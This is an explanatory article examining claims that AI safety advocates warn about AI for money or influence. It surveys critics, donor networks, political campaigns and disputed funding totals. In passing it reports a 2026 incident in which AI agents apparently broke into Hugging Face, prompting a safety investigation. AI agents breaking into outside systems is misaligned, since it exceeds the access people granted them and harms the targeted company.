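# Competition for funding and influence as an alleged motive for AI safety advocacy

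## What is the accusation, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some people in the field warn that such systems could cause human extinction. Critics reply that these warnings bring in grants, press coverage and influence over law, partly at the expense of researchers who work on other problems with AI. A motive claim is the claim that advocates warn about AI danger because they gain money, standing or power from doing so. Investors, journalists and researchers have made different versions of this claim, some about non-profit groups and some about AI companies.

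The gravest warnings concern existential risk, which usually means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, though usage varies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, but the paper itself uses "existential risk" only for extinction. According to the glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), some researchers use the term for a threat to the existence of a particular person or community.

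### The parties and what they compete for

Safety organisations are non-profits whose main work is AI safety research, evaluation or advocacy. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Redwood Research does more technical work, such as its 2026 investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

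AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. It grew out of older studies of technology and society. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the field gained momentum when systems in use began to do visible, documented harm. AI safety took shape in the mid-2010s around alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The two fields overlap despite their disputes. Bristow and colleagues treat the opposed camps as stereotypes because many people fit neither, and members of both support many of the same policies.

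Universities employ many of the researchers in both fields, and many other academics who study AI. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ safety researchers too, and some of their executives issue warnings much like those of the non-profits, but they also have products to sell and competitors to beat.

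Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity (*How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences*, Observer, 2026). Governments fund research too. UK Research and Innovation, a British public funding body, supported one of the three people who wrote *Views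 on AI aren't binary*.

The complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected from the ethics side go beyond grants, the most obvious thing to compete for. They include recruiting college students, placing sympathetic people in influential positions and setting the terms in which governments respond to AI. Groups can compete for press coverage too. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a partisan attack on safety donors, objects that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports and gets a significant part of its money from Coefficient Giving.

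Influence over law may be worth more than any of these. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that money from the AI safety side has entered US election campaigns. Access to legislators has also become easier. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate on extinction risk, used to struggle for their attention, but when he went to Washington in the autumn of 2026 to see one member of Congress, by his account about six came through the room with urgent questions. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, offers the episode as a sign that politicians have begun to listen. A critic could cite it as a sign that raising alarm can bring influence.

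### Three versions of the motive claim

The simplest version concerns fundraising by non-profits. David Wojick, an adviser to the American advocacy group CFACT, says that EA organisations collect donations and pass them to campaign groups, which then publicise the danger that the donors paid them to address. "Raising the alarm is part of fundraising," he writes in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He wrote that members of a whole new profession "are paid to be doomers", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster. He included the "AI ethicist" as well as the "AI safety expert" in this profession, so his charge also covers many of the people who accuse safety organisations of the same thing.

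Another version of the accusation, prominent in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, is that safety researchers take money and attention that ethics researchers need. This assumes that money and attention for AI problems are limited, so that what one group gains another loses. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper on expectations about AI that could match people across most tasks, argues that imagined threats draw attention and resources away from urgent present problems.

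Swoboda and colleagues set out a closely related "Distraction Argument" as a formal inference. Its first premise lists four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: hype and investment increase; technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation; companies steer public debate towards the future; and political leaders write laws for AI systems that do not yet exist. A further premise is that, if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them. The argument contains no claim about motives. The distraction could happen even if every safety researcher regretted it, so a critic who alleges a motive has to add that safety researchers sought the money or attention and shaped their warnings to get it.

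The accusation against companies is that frontier developers use alarm to sell products or block rivals. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of invoking unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller competitors while seeking more influence over regulation. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the firms it covers, often by raising costs for smaller rivals. Scott Alexander, who rejects the whole accusation in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), distinguishes capture from two other claims about companies. One is that warnings of danger advertise a product, because a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The other is that talk of extinction draws attention away from plagiarism and water use.

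These stories about companies need different evidence. The advertising story requires only that customers or investors find a dangerous product attractive, so it could be true even in a country with no AI law. The capture story requires legislators to pass rules that cost small firms proportionately more than large ones. The distraction story requires that legislators would have passed laws on copyright, surveillance or labour if the warnings hadn't diverted them. A company's aims might also conflict, since a warning that persuades a regulator could frighten off a customer.

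Critics often combine the charges against non-profits and companies. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* describes founders, employees and activists as one network that wants to be the gatekeeper of AI and to exclude smaller firms through compliance costs. These groups do have ties, some of them financial, but their incentives differ. A non-profit that depends on donations may raise more money when donors are afraid, and it has no competing product to protect. A frontier developer that calls for strict rules might have to follow them itself.

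Alarm can also serve the interests of someone other than the person who raises it. Andreessen describes this with two labels from the history of American alcohol prohibition. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, "Baptists" are the missionaries of the panic, and "Bootleggers" are those who earn money from the resulting regulation. He thinks the Bootleggers use sincere Baptists as cover. Bristow and colleagues make the milder point that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. If that happens, the campaigners may be naive, but they are the wrong people to accuse of self-interest.

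### Four premises

An accuser who wants to move from "these people profit" to "other researchers suffer for it, and the warnings deserve less belief" needs four premises:

1. Advocates gain from alarm.
2. The gain comes at others' expense.
3. The prospect of gain causes or distorts the advocacy.
4. The motive is a reason to believe the warnings less.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. In an invented case, a small non-profit tests AI models and reports that one of them gives dangerous help to people who want to grow a virus. A month later, a donor who has read the report sends the group $1 million.

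If alarm about AI leads a donor to give a safety non-profit $1 million, the non-profit has gained, but whether anyone has lost depends on what she would otherwise have done with the money. If she would have left it in her investment account, no other researcher is worse off. If she had promised it to a group that checks hiring software for racial bias, that group has lost that money. The size of the gain can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the non-profit receives $1 million in both.

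Suppose the donor did divert the money from the other group. The prospect of money may still have had no effect on the report. The staff might have run the tests and written up the results before they had heard of the donor, and they might have published without being paid. But if they now hope for a second grant, they have a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as income, could distort their professional judgement, whether or not it does. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a real example. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, gets most of its money from Tallinn, who also led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. The article treats SaferAI's three downgrades as a sign that the ratings are not simply friendly, but still objects to the arrangement. Both judgements can be right,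 because people can have a conflict of interest without it distorting their work.

Suppose money did shape the report, and the director chose the test because the donor worried about viruses. Readers may still have no reason to doubt the result. If the report contains the full procedure, and two university laboratories with nothing to gain repeat it and get the same result, the finding no longer depends on the director's word. Calling it false because of where it came from, without examining it, would be the genetic fallacy. Andreessen attacks motives himself, but he accepts this point. He writes in his a16z essay that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and that the arguments of both Baptists and Bootleggers need an answer on their merits. Motive matters more for a forecast that nobody can yet check, because the reader has to rely partly on the forecaster's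 judgement.

Not every complaint depends on all four premises. The complaint that AI safety deprives other research of funding depends on the premise that the field gains at others' expense, but it could be justified even if every warning were honest and correct. The complaint that the warnings are unreliable doesn't depend on that premise, since a group funded entirely by new money could still exaggerate.

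The premises also apply to people who say that the danger is small. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he argues that industry insiders and political groups with interests of their own are promoting much of the accusation against these groups. An investor in AI companies gains if the public stays calm. If he asks whether a safety organisation's interests shape what it says, and whether they should lower anyone's confidence in its arguments, the same questions apply to him.

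### Deceit, motivated reasoning and selection

Money can shape advocacy without anyone lying, and much of the disagreement over motive claims comes from treating every influence of money as a lie. An advocate is consciously deceitful if they give a warning because it pays, when they do not believe it or believe only a weaker version. Andreessen's description of Bootleggers as "cynical operators" suggests this kind of deceit.

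An advocate engaged in motivated reasoning is sincere, but her interests affect how she weighs evidence. A researcher whose job depends on AI being dangerous might recheck a reassuring result three times and accept an alarming one after a single look. Concern for her standing among colleagues, or the wish to think her own work important, could have the same effect even if her pay were not at stake.

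Selection works through the funder's choice of people. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers think an AI catastrophe likely and 80 do not, and that a donor who fears catastrophe hires ten people for a new organisation, all from the 20. An outsider who asks the staff will find all ten alarmed. None of them has lied or changed his mind for money, and their arguments are as good or bad as before, but their agreement is better evidence of how they were hired than of how likely a catastrophe is. The donor may also have acted in good faith, since people who want a problem solved tend to hire those who think it exists.

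Funders can select topics as well as people. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution that would watch public sources for signs of AI escaping human control, and recommends philanthropy as its main source of funding. It also warns that AI safety donors hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk, which could affect what the institution monitors and how it presents its findings.

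Evidence against one of these mechanisms can fail to count against another. A costly signal is a sacrifice that someone would be unlikely to make without believing the claim, such as resigning from a company and giving up valuable shares to speak about its products. Such a sacrifice is strong evidence against deceit but much weaker evidence against selection, because a donor who wants committed staff would look for people who had made one.

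## Who accuses safety organisations of seeking money and influence?

Most of the accusations against safety organisations and their donors come from two groups. AI ethics researchers object mainly to the money's effect on other research, while American conservatives and technology investors object mainly to its effect on politics.

### The complaint from AI ethics

In 2022 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, published an article in Wired called "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Bristow and colleagues, who collected the grievances of both fields, cite it among their sources for the complaints that talk of existential risk distracts regulators, academics and funders from serious present harms, and that it helps recruit staff for the companies responsible for those harms.

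The recruitment complaint has some force even for people who take the danger seriously. If a donor pays students to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and the students then join a frontier developer, the donation may speed up what the donor fears. The Economist concedes part of this in a leader that the Hindustan Times also ran, as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It says that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and that the extra competition has probably sped up AI development. Neither complaint depends on the donor having selfish motives.

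Two open letters in 2023 brought the dispute to a wider public. After the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Gebru and other critics replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the AI industry was already causing. The Center for AI Safety followed with a Statement on AI Risk, and in June a *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It complained that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. The linguist Emily Bender suggested that members of the elite dwell on extinction because AI probably won't hurt them until it has hurt everybody else. Her claim is about whose suffering people notice and does not involve money.

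Bristow and colleagues report that many ethics researchers struggled to attract attention and funding. Some suffered professionally for raising concerns about algorithmic harms, often at companies that now invest heavily in AI safety or at least pay lip service to it. Meanwhile, they saw members of the safety community gloat over press coverage. These experiences don't show that AI safety took money from ethics research, though they understandably gave that impression. Some of the complaints are hard to trace because Bristow and colleagues withheld seven references to protect individuals.

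Some on the safety side deny that there is a resource imbalance. For this denial, the survey cites a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post by Steven Byrnes, who called the "X distracts from Y" argument a thinly disguised fight over group status and politics. By his account, the people who complain of distraction are the ones competing for standing. Bristow and colleagues also cite the post as an example of safety researchers dismissing ethics researchers' concerns. People on the safety side say that critics call them fearmongers or religious cranks without answering their arguments, and that colleagues have punished them socially and professionally for raising the danger in good faith.

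Bristow and colleagues think much of this hostility comes from a disagreement about facts. The two fields give very different probabilities to AI escaping human control, which feeds disputes over how limited resources are and whether the other side is sincere. A researcher who thinks the catastrophe is nearly impossible needs another explanation for why intelligent people devote their careers to preventing it, and money is an obvious candidate.

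AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, has tried to explain the imbalance in resources without accusing anyone of greed. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that EA and longtermism "receive outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. They define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. They blame a method of calculation in which even a 1% chance of affecting every future generation, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, outweighs any benefit to people alive now. A donor who reasons this way will put extinction ahead of discrimination in hiring, however good the evidence of discrimination is. Loi et al. think near-term and long-term work will remain in conflict until longtermists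 give up this calculation.

This is a stronger argument than a charge of greed, because it explains how a sincere donor could neglect other work. But if it were right, such donors would leave little for present needs, and EA donors as a group do not behave like that, at least by their own account. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development have received much more money than AI for many years. Money for malaria nets does not fund research on biased hiring software, however, so AlgorithmWatch could still be right that such research is neglected, even if it is wrong about the calculation.

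Loi and colleagues offer thin evidence of neglect. They base their claim that existential risk takes up a substantial portion of alignment funding on job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025. These advertisements show what two companies wanted to hire for, but they do not cover philanthropic grants. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest, since groups like it would gain if funders accepted the argument.

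### Paid advisers in Washington

Politico applied the accusation to American politics in 2023. In October its reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote about "a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers", supported by Open Philanthropy, that had, in the headline's words, taken over Washington. In December *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism who were dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI.

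Loi and colleagues cite the case of Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. A senator has perhaps 20 to 50 personal staff, who draft legislation and advise on positions, so one person who knows a technical subject can have a lot of influence. Loi and colleagues add that European Union lobbying rules would typically require more transparency about such a placement.

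The case is evidence of access, but not of what the access achieved. Loi and colleagues cite no source for the placement, and they name no clause, hearing or vote that changed because Katz was in the office. They also give no evidence that Schumer chose Heinrich because of the fellowship.

Critics have also disagreed about what the influence was for. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), EA think tanks used their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish China policy that treated AI as the new arms race. Two years later, the Trump administration called EA a threat to America's lead over China. These charges don't strictly contradict each other, since a group could want both to restrict China's access to AI and to slow development at home. But critics who say that donors bought American policy should specify which policy they mean.

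In November 2025, the conservative Washington Examiner ran two investigations by Robert Schmad, listed on its *effective altruism* page, into fellows whom an EA-linked non-profit had placed in government offices and a media fellowship funded by technology donors. The Examiner's later *From effective altruists to MAGA* covers Humans First, a campaign that effective altruists helped start. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the campaign's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before release. Some Trump allies wonder if the campaign is "astroturf", a front for wealthy interests posing as a popular movement. Even if effective altruists started it, the signatures of people who share so little of their politics are some evidence that concern about AI has spread beyond them.

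### A few donors and many organisations

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, argues that the number of groups warning about AI gives a false impression of wide support. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money, over $1 billion by her count, to a small circle of EA donors, and concludes that the movement is "top down". The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud after it collapsed in 2022.

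The argument matters because a legislator might otherwise count these groups' views as hundreds of independent opinions. If a few donors selected the groups for their views, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Fortune that the field is more fragmented and less sinister than such accusations suggest. Weiss-Blatt's own map includes university laboratories, non-profits and blogs, which use similar language without necessarily coordinating. That is a fair answer to a charge of conspiracy, but Weiss-Blatt's argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, because donors can choose which groups to fund without the groups coordinating. A stronger reply would show how many of these groups, or the people in them, held their views before they were funded.

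In a November 2025 post on X, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to blame Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he has also accused people who warn about AI of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

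An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, as leaders across the political spectrum agreed, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both. The spokesperson defended the organisation's opinions but did not answer Sacks's claim about the effect of its money.

Adelstein came closer to answering Sacks's claim that donors had bought the public's distrust of AI. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the fears that the billionaires talk about. If the donors had caused the distrust, Americans should share more of the donors' fears. He gave Fortune no survey to support this, and people who are generally alarmed about AI might worry about things the donors don't mention. Still, Sacks's claim is harder to prove, and his poll is poor evidence for it. China and the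 United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, and a single comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of grants. US figures from before and after the donors began to spend heavily would be better evidence.

### The White House campaign

The accusation reached its largest audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read public warning and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower development. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, gives an accuser's account of what happened next on X. Right-wing commentators asked whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign. One of them, Kevin Bass, traced funding to non-profits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. As others joined in, the label "Effective Altruism"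 (EA) kept coming up. EA donors had supported the field openly for years, although DataRepublican presents the connection as a discovery. DataRepublican also asks the newsletter's readers to buy subscriptions, and so can profit from alarm too.

The administration joined in within days. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, dated the administration's attacks on effective altruism to the week of 15 September. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were portraying effective altruists as the enemy. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The following week, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

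A memo against effective altruism also circulated in the White House that week. According to Axios, as cited in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), the memo called the movement catastrophist, globalist and cultish, and said it conflicted with the administration's economic and nationalist programme. Khaleej Times reports that the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", a jibe at their concern for animal suffering.

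These are complaints about loyalty and values. Nobody in the reported passages accuses safety researchers of warning about AI for money, and someone who cared more about shrimp than families could still be right about AI. The attack also seems inconsistent with the ethics-side critique, since a year earlier AlgorithmWatch had partly attributed EA's outsized resources to how well its ideas matched the politics of this same administration.

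*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the campaign told Fortune it was a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement, at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In his reply, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he points to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which reports that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends and estimates that this money will save over 340,000 lives. Singer acknowledges that some effective altruists put preventing extinction above every short-term concern, and he thinks this is what angered the administration. The charitable record is a good answer to anyone who calls EA a sham, but it has no bearing on whether AI safety groups gain from fear.

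The Economist complained that the administration's supporters would rather attack the people making the argument than the argument itself. But it agreed with them that EA's moral calculations lead to some odd conclusions, because they give little weight to duties such as keeping promises or looking after family.

By November, EA organisations were treating the attacks partly as a communication problem. Robinson told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith, and that it could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of the giving platform Giving What We Can, thought it good that EA has no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes goes untold. Robinson also said the movement was "on an up" after several difficult years and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York, though a critic could fairly note that a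 period of alarm about AI had not hurt the movement.

### Mapping the network

Some accusers have tried to document how safety organisations gain. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a self-reinforcing system. AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them. In the group's account, the resulting fear strengthens the demand for evaluators with more power. If governments then required AI companies to host outside evaluators, METR and similar groups might become the official judges of a danger they had helped to define.

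That incentive is real, and it would exist even if everyone at METR were honest. Financial auditors have a similar incentive, which is why people ask who pays them and what rules they follow. But much of the article is about things that don't help a reader judge whether METR measures AI systems accurately. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. It also criticises a former adviser to an OpenAI grant programme for proposing limits on Trump's Facebook posts in 2021.

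In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a more detailed investigation. It alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists to turn the break-in at Hugging Face into public support for a slowdown. It lays out a sequence of events from July to September:

- 23 July: Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI bill in Congress, two days after the date the Review gives for the disclosure of the break-in.
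- 28 July: about 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, with organisational help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.
- 26 August: METR and Redwood published their investigation of the break-in.
- September: Coxon resigned, and Amodei's essay followed.

The Review then connects the four non-profits to EA, but by ties of very different kinds.

| Organisation | Grants or donations to it that the Review reports | Other ties that the Review reports |
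|---|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards | None | One leader's forum account, conference talk, former job and advisory post; another's former job and a political donation he made |
| Encode AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Future of Life Institute | None to EA beyond these funders |
| METR | None | Its founder's forum account and student society; its start inside a group led by the researcher Paul Christiano |
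| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving; FTX Future Fund; Survival and Flourishing Fund; Future of Life Institute | Its founder's forum account and past relationship with an FTX executive |

The Review traces money to two of the four groups. For the other two, it relies on who people know, where they used to work and where they post. One of these links is weak because of the dates. The Review notes that Longview Philanthropy, where Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director from 2024 to 2025, received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But FTX collapsed in 2022, well before he arrived.

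Readers of the METR and Redwood investigation might reasonably want to know about some of the personal ties. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who wrote it, is married to Christiano and used to work at Coefficient Giving, a large donor to Redwood. The Review also lists five accounts on a public discussion forum, which are much weaker evidence, but leaves out the closest family tie between EA and Anthropic. The Standard reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and once shared a home with Dario Amodei, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another of Anthropic's founders.

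The Review's affiliations also need checking. It says Tallinn founded and currently leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several co-founders of the institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark has been its public leader for most of its history. The Review also calls Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, an effective altruist, although he is best known as an advocate of technological progress.

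The Review's most interesting evidence concerns Coxon's announcement. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted him within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. This is good evidence that he had arranged publicity and that some people in the field knew what was coming. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and the Review doesn't show that any donor planned or paid for the announcement. It prints no response from the people it names. It accepts that their recommendations could reduce existential risk, but suggests that AI safety may be a cover for the network's "ultimate motives". It never says what those motives are, so the suggestion is too vague to test.

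### The accusers' own connections

Johnston applied a similar method to the people making the accusation. With AI tools, he ran keyword searches on X, collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law could replace new regulation. All nine spiked straight after Coxon's resignation.

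Johnston concludes that an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives generated and amplified much of the backlash. He names two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm a16z, which funds some of this advocacy. He also names Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors, and the All-In podcast, which he links to the White House. These ties vary in strength, as the Review's do. A16z's funding is a direct financial link, but Johnston says some commentators' connections to the industry are uncertain.

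He concedes that several prolific accounts, including those of Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, have no known industry ties. He also grants that the arguments were around long before September. A few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, joined in because they regard safety fears as industry hype.

The sudden spike is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views, and a post that popular would set off a burst of hostile replies whether or not anyone organised them. The Review makes a similar inference from timing when it treats a run of events after the Hugging Face break-in as a plan. Johnston chose his sample by searching for accounts that were pushing the accusation, then examined their connections. This method can show that industry-linked accounts took part, but it can't show what share of all the criticism came from them.

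Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety commitments, so he belongs to the kind of group under attack and benefits if readers attribute the backlash to industry money. Anyone can check whether a16z funds the groups he names, but his larger claim, that industry and its allies drove much of the backlash, depends on which accounts he chose to count.

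## How much money is there, and where does it come from?

Published estimates of the money behind AI safety range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $43 billion. They differ mainly because some count only grants meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, while others add global health funding, election donations and pledges that donors haven't yet paid.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives one of the lower figures. It reports that wealthy technology donors spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" over the past decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously.

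### Weiss-Blatt's totals

At the end of 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks used against the safety groups, put the field's funding at half a billion dollars in her Techdirt article *2023*. She counted grants that EA organisations had made since 2014, using amounts from the funders' websites and public lists of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The total covers work on existential and similar risks from advanced AI, but not work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or the labour market, so it is a reasonable guide to what EA donors had spent on AI safety.

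People soon used the figure in arguments about priorities. The psychologist Steven Pinker said the same money could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, which implies a cost of $5,000 a life. His comparison assumes that the total is about right and that the donors would otherwise have paid for malaria prevention.

Weiss-Blatt later said she had missed $665 million at the Future of Life Institute in both her first total and an updated one of $883 million. With that money added, she put the first total at about $1.1 billion, more than double her original figure, and the updated one at about $1.5 billion. She made the correction in a post on X, which is copied in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks.

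The $665 million was the value of the cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave the institute in 2021. The institute can spend it over many years, on work on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. The half billion was money that funders had granted to others, so adding the two figures together mixes savings with spending. Because of Buterin's gift, the Techdirt article's claim that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds can hardly be true of any period that includes 2021.

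Her most recent total, dated 17 October 2026, is $2.879 billion. That is nearly six times the first figure, but donations may not have grown that much. If the new total includes the institute's money, as she has said it should, more than a quarter of the increase comes from Buterin's gift.

Any total of this kind can also count the same money twice. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a fund, and the fund passes $8 million of it to a laboratory. Adding up every funder's grants gives $18 million, although the foundation gave only $10 million. The Long-Term Future Fund raises money from donors and regrants it, so anyone adding its grants to Open Philanthropy's has to subtract whatever Open Philanthropy gave the fund. FTX's grants may need a different correction, because some of the money it promised before its collapse may never have arrived.

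### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

In spring 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative American advocacy group, published a much larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine*. The executive summary adds $5.9 billion that a network of donors has already spent to $37.8 billion that they have publicly promised. It gives no starting year for the spending.

The $5.9 billion is far too high as an estimate of AI safety funding. Two-thirds of it is Coefficient Giving's grants, which the summary puts at $3.9 billion, and Coefficient is also a large funder of global health and farm animal welfare. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* says Coefficient has reportedly directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 12% of its giving over that period. The wiki is machine-generated and the figure is second-hand, but even if the true amount were five times as high, it would be less than half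 of the $3.9 billion.

The summary also includes donors and intermediaries with wide political interests. It names LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as members of the funding network. It lists the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which handle money for many progressive causes, as part of the network's infrastructure. When a donation passes through an intermediary, it appears in both the donor's and the intermediary's accounts, so a total that adds both sets of accounts counts it twice.

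Accounts of the group's figures on political giving differ. According to the executive summary, 99.8% of the network's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, applies the same percentage to political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. A New York Post article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, describes the $611 million as the combined donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. These descriptions are unlikely to all be right, and none of them shows how much safety organisations received.

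The $37.8 billion seems to be an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away. Buzzetti says that the founders "have pledged another $40 billion", which looks like the same figure rounded up. They have pledged 80% of their personal stakes in the company, and they hold about a tenth of it, going by the share counts in its October stock-market filing. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so the founders' stakes would have been worth about $38 billion and the pledge about $30 billion. The Bull Moose figure is therefore roughly the right size, though a little high on this calculation.

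The pledge has since roughly tripled in value, although the founders haven't increased the percentage they intend to give. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it in October at $79.4 billion, using the price from the latest private funding round. By late November, Anthropic had sold shares to the public at $83 each, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported a value of $112 billion. Each dollar added to the share price adds about $1.35 billion, so a funding total that includes the pledge can change by billions in a day.

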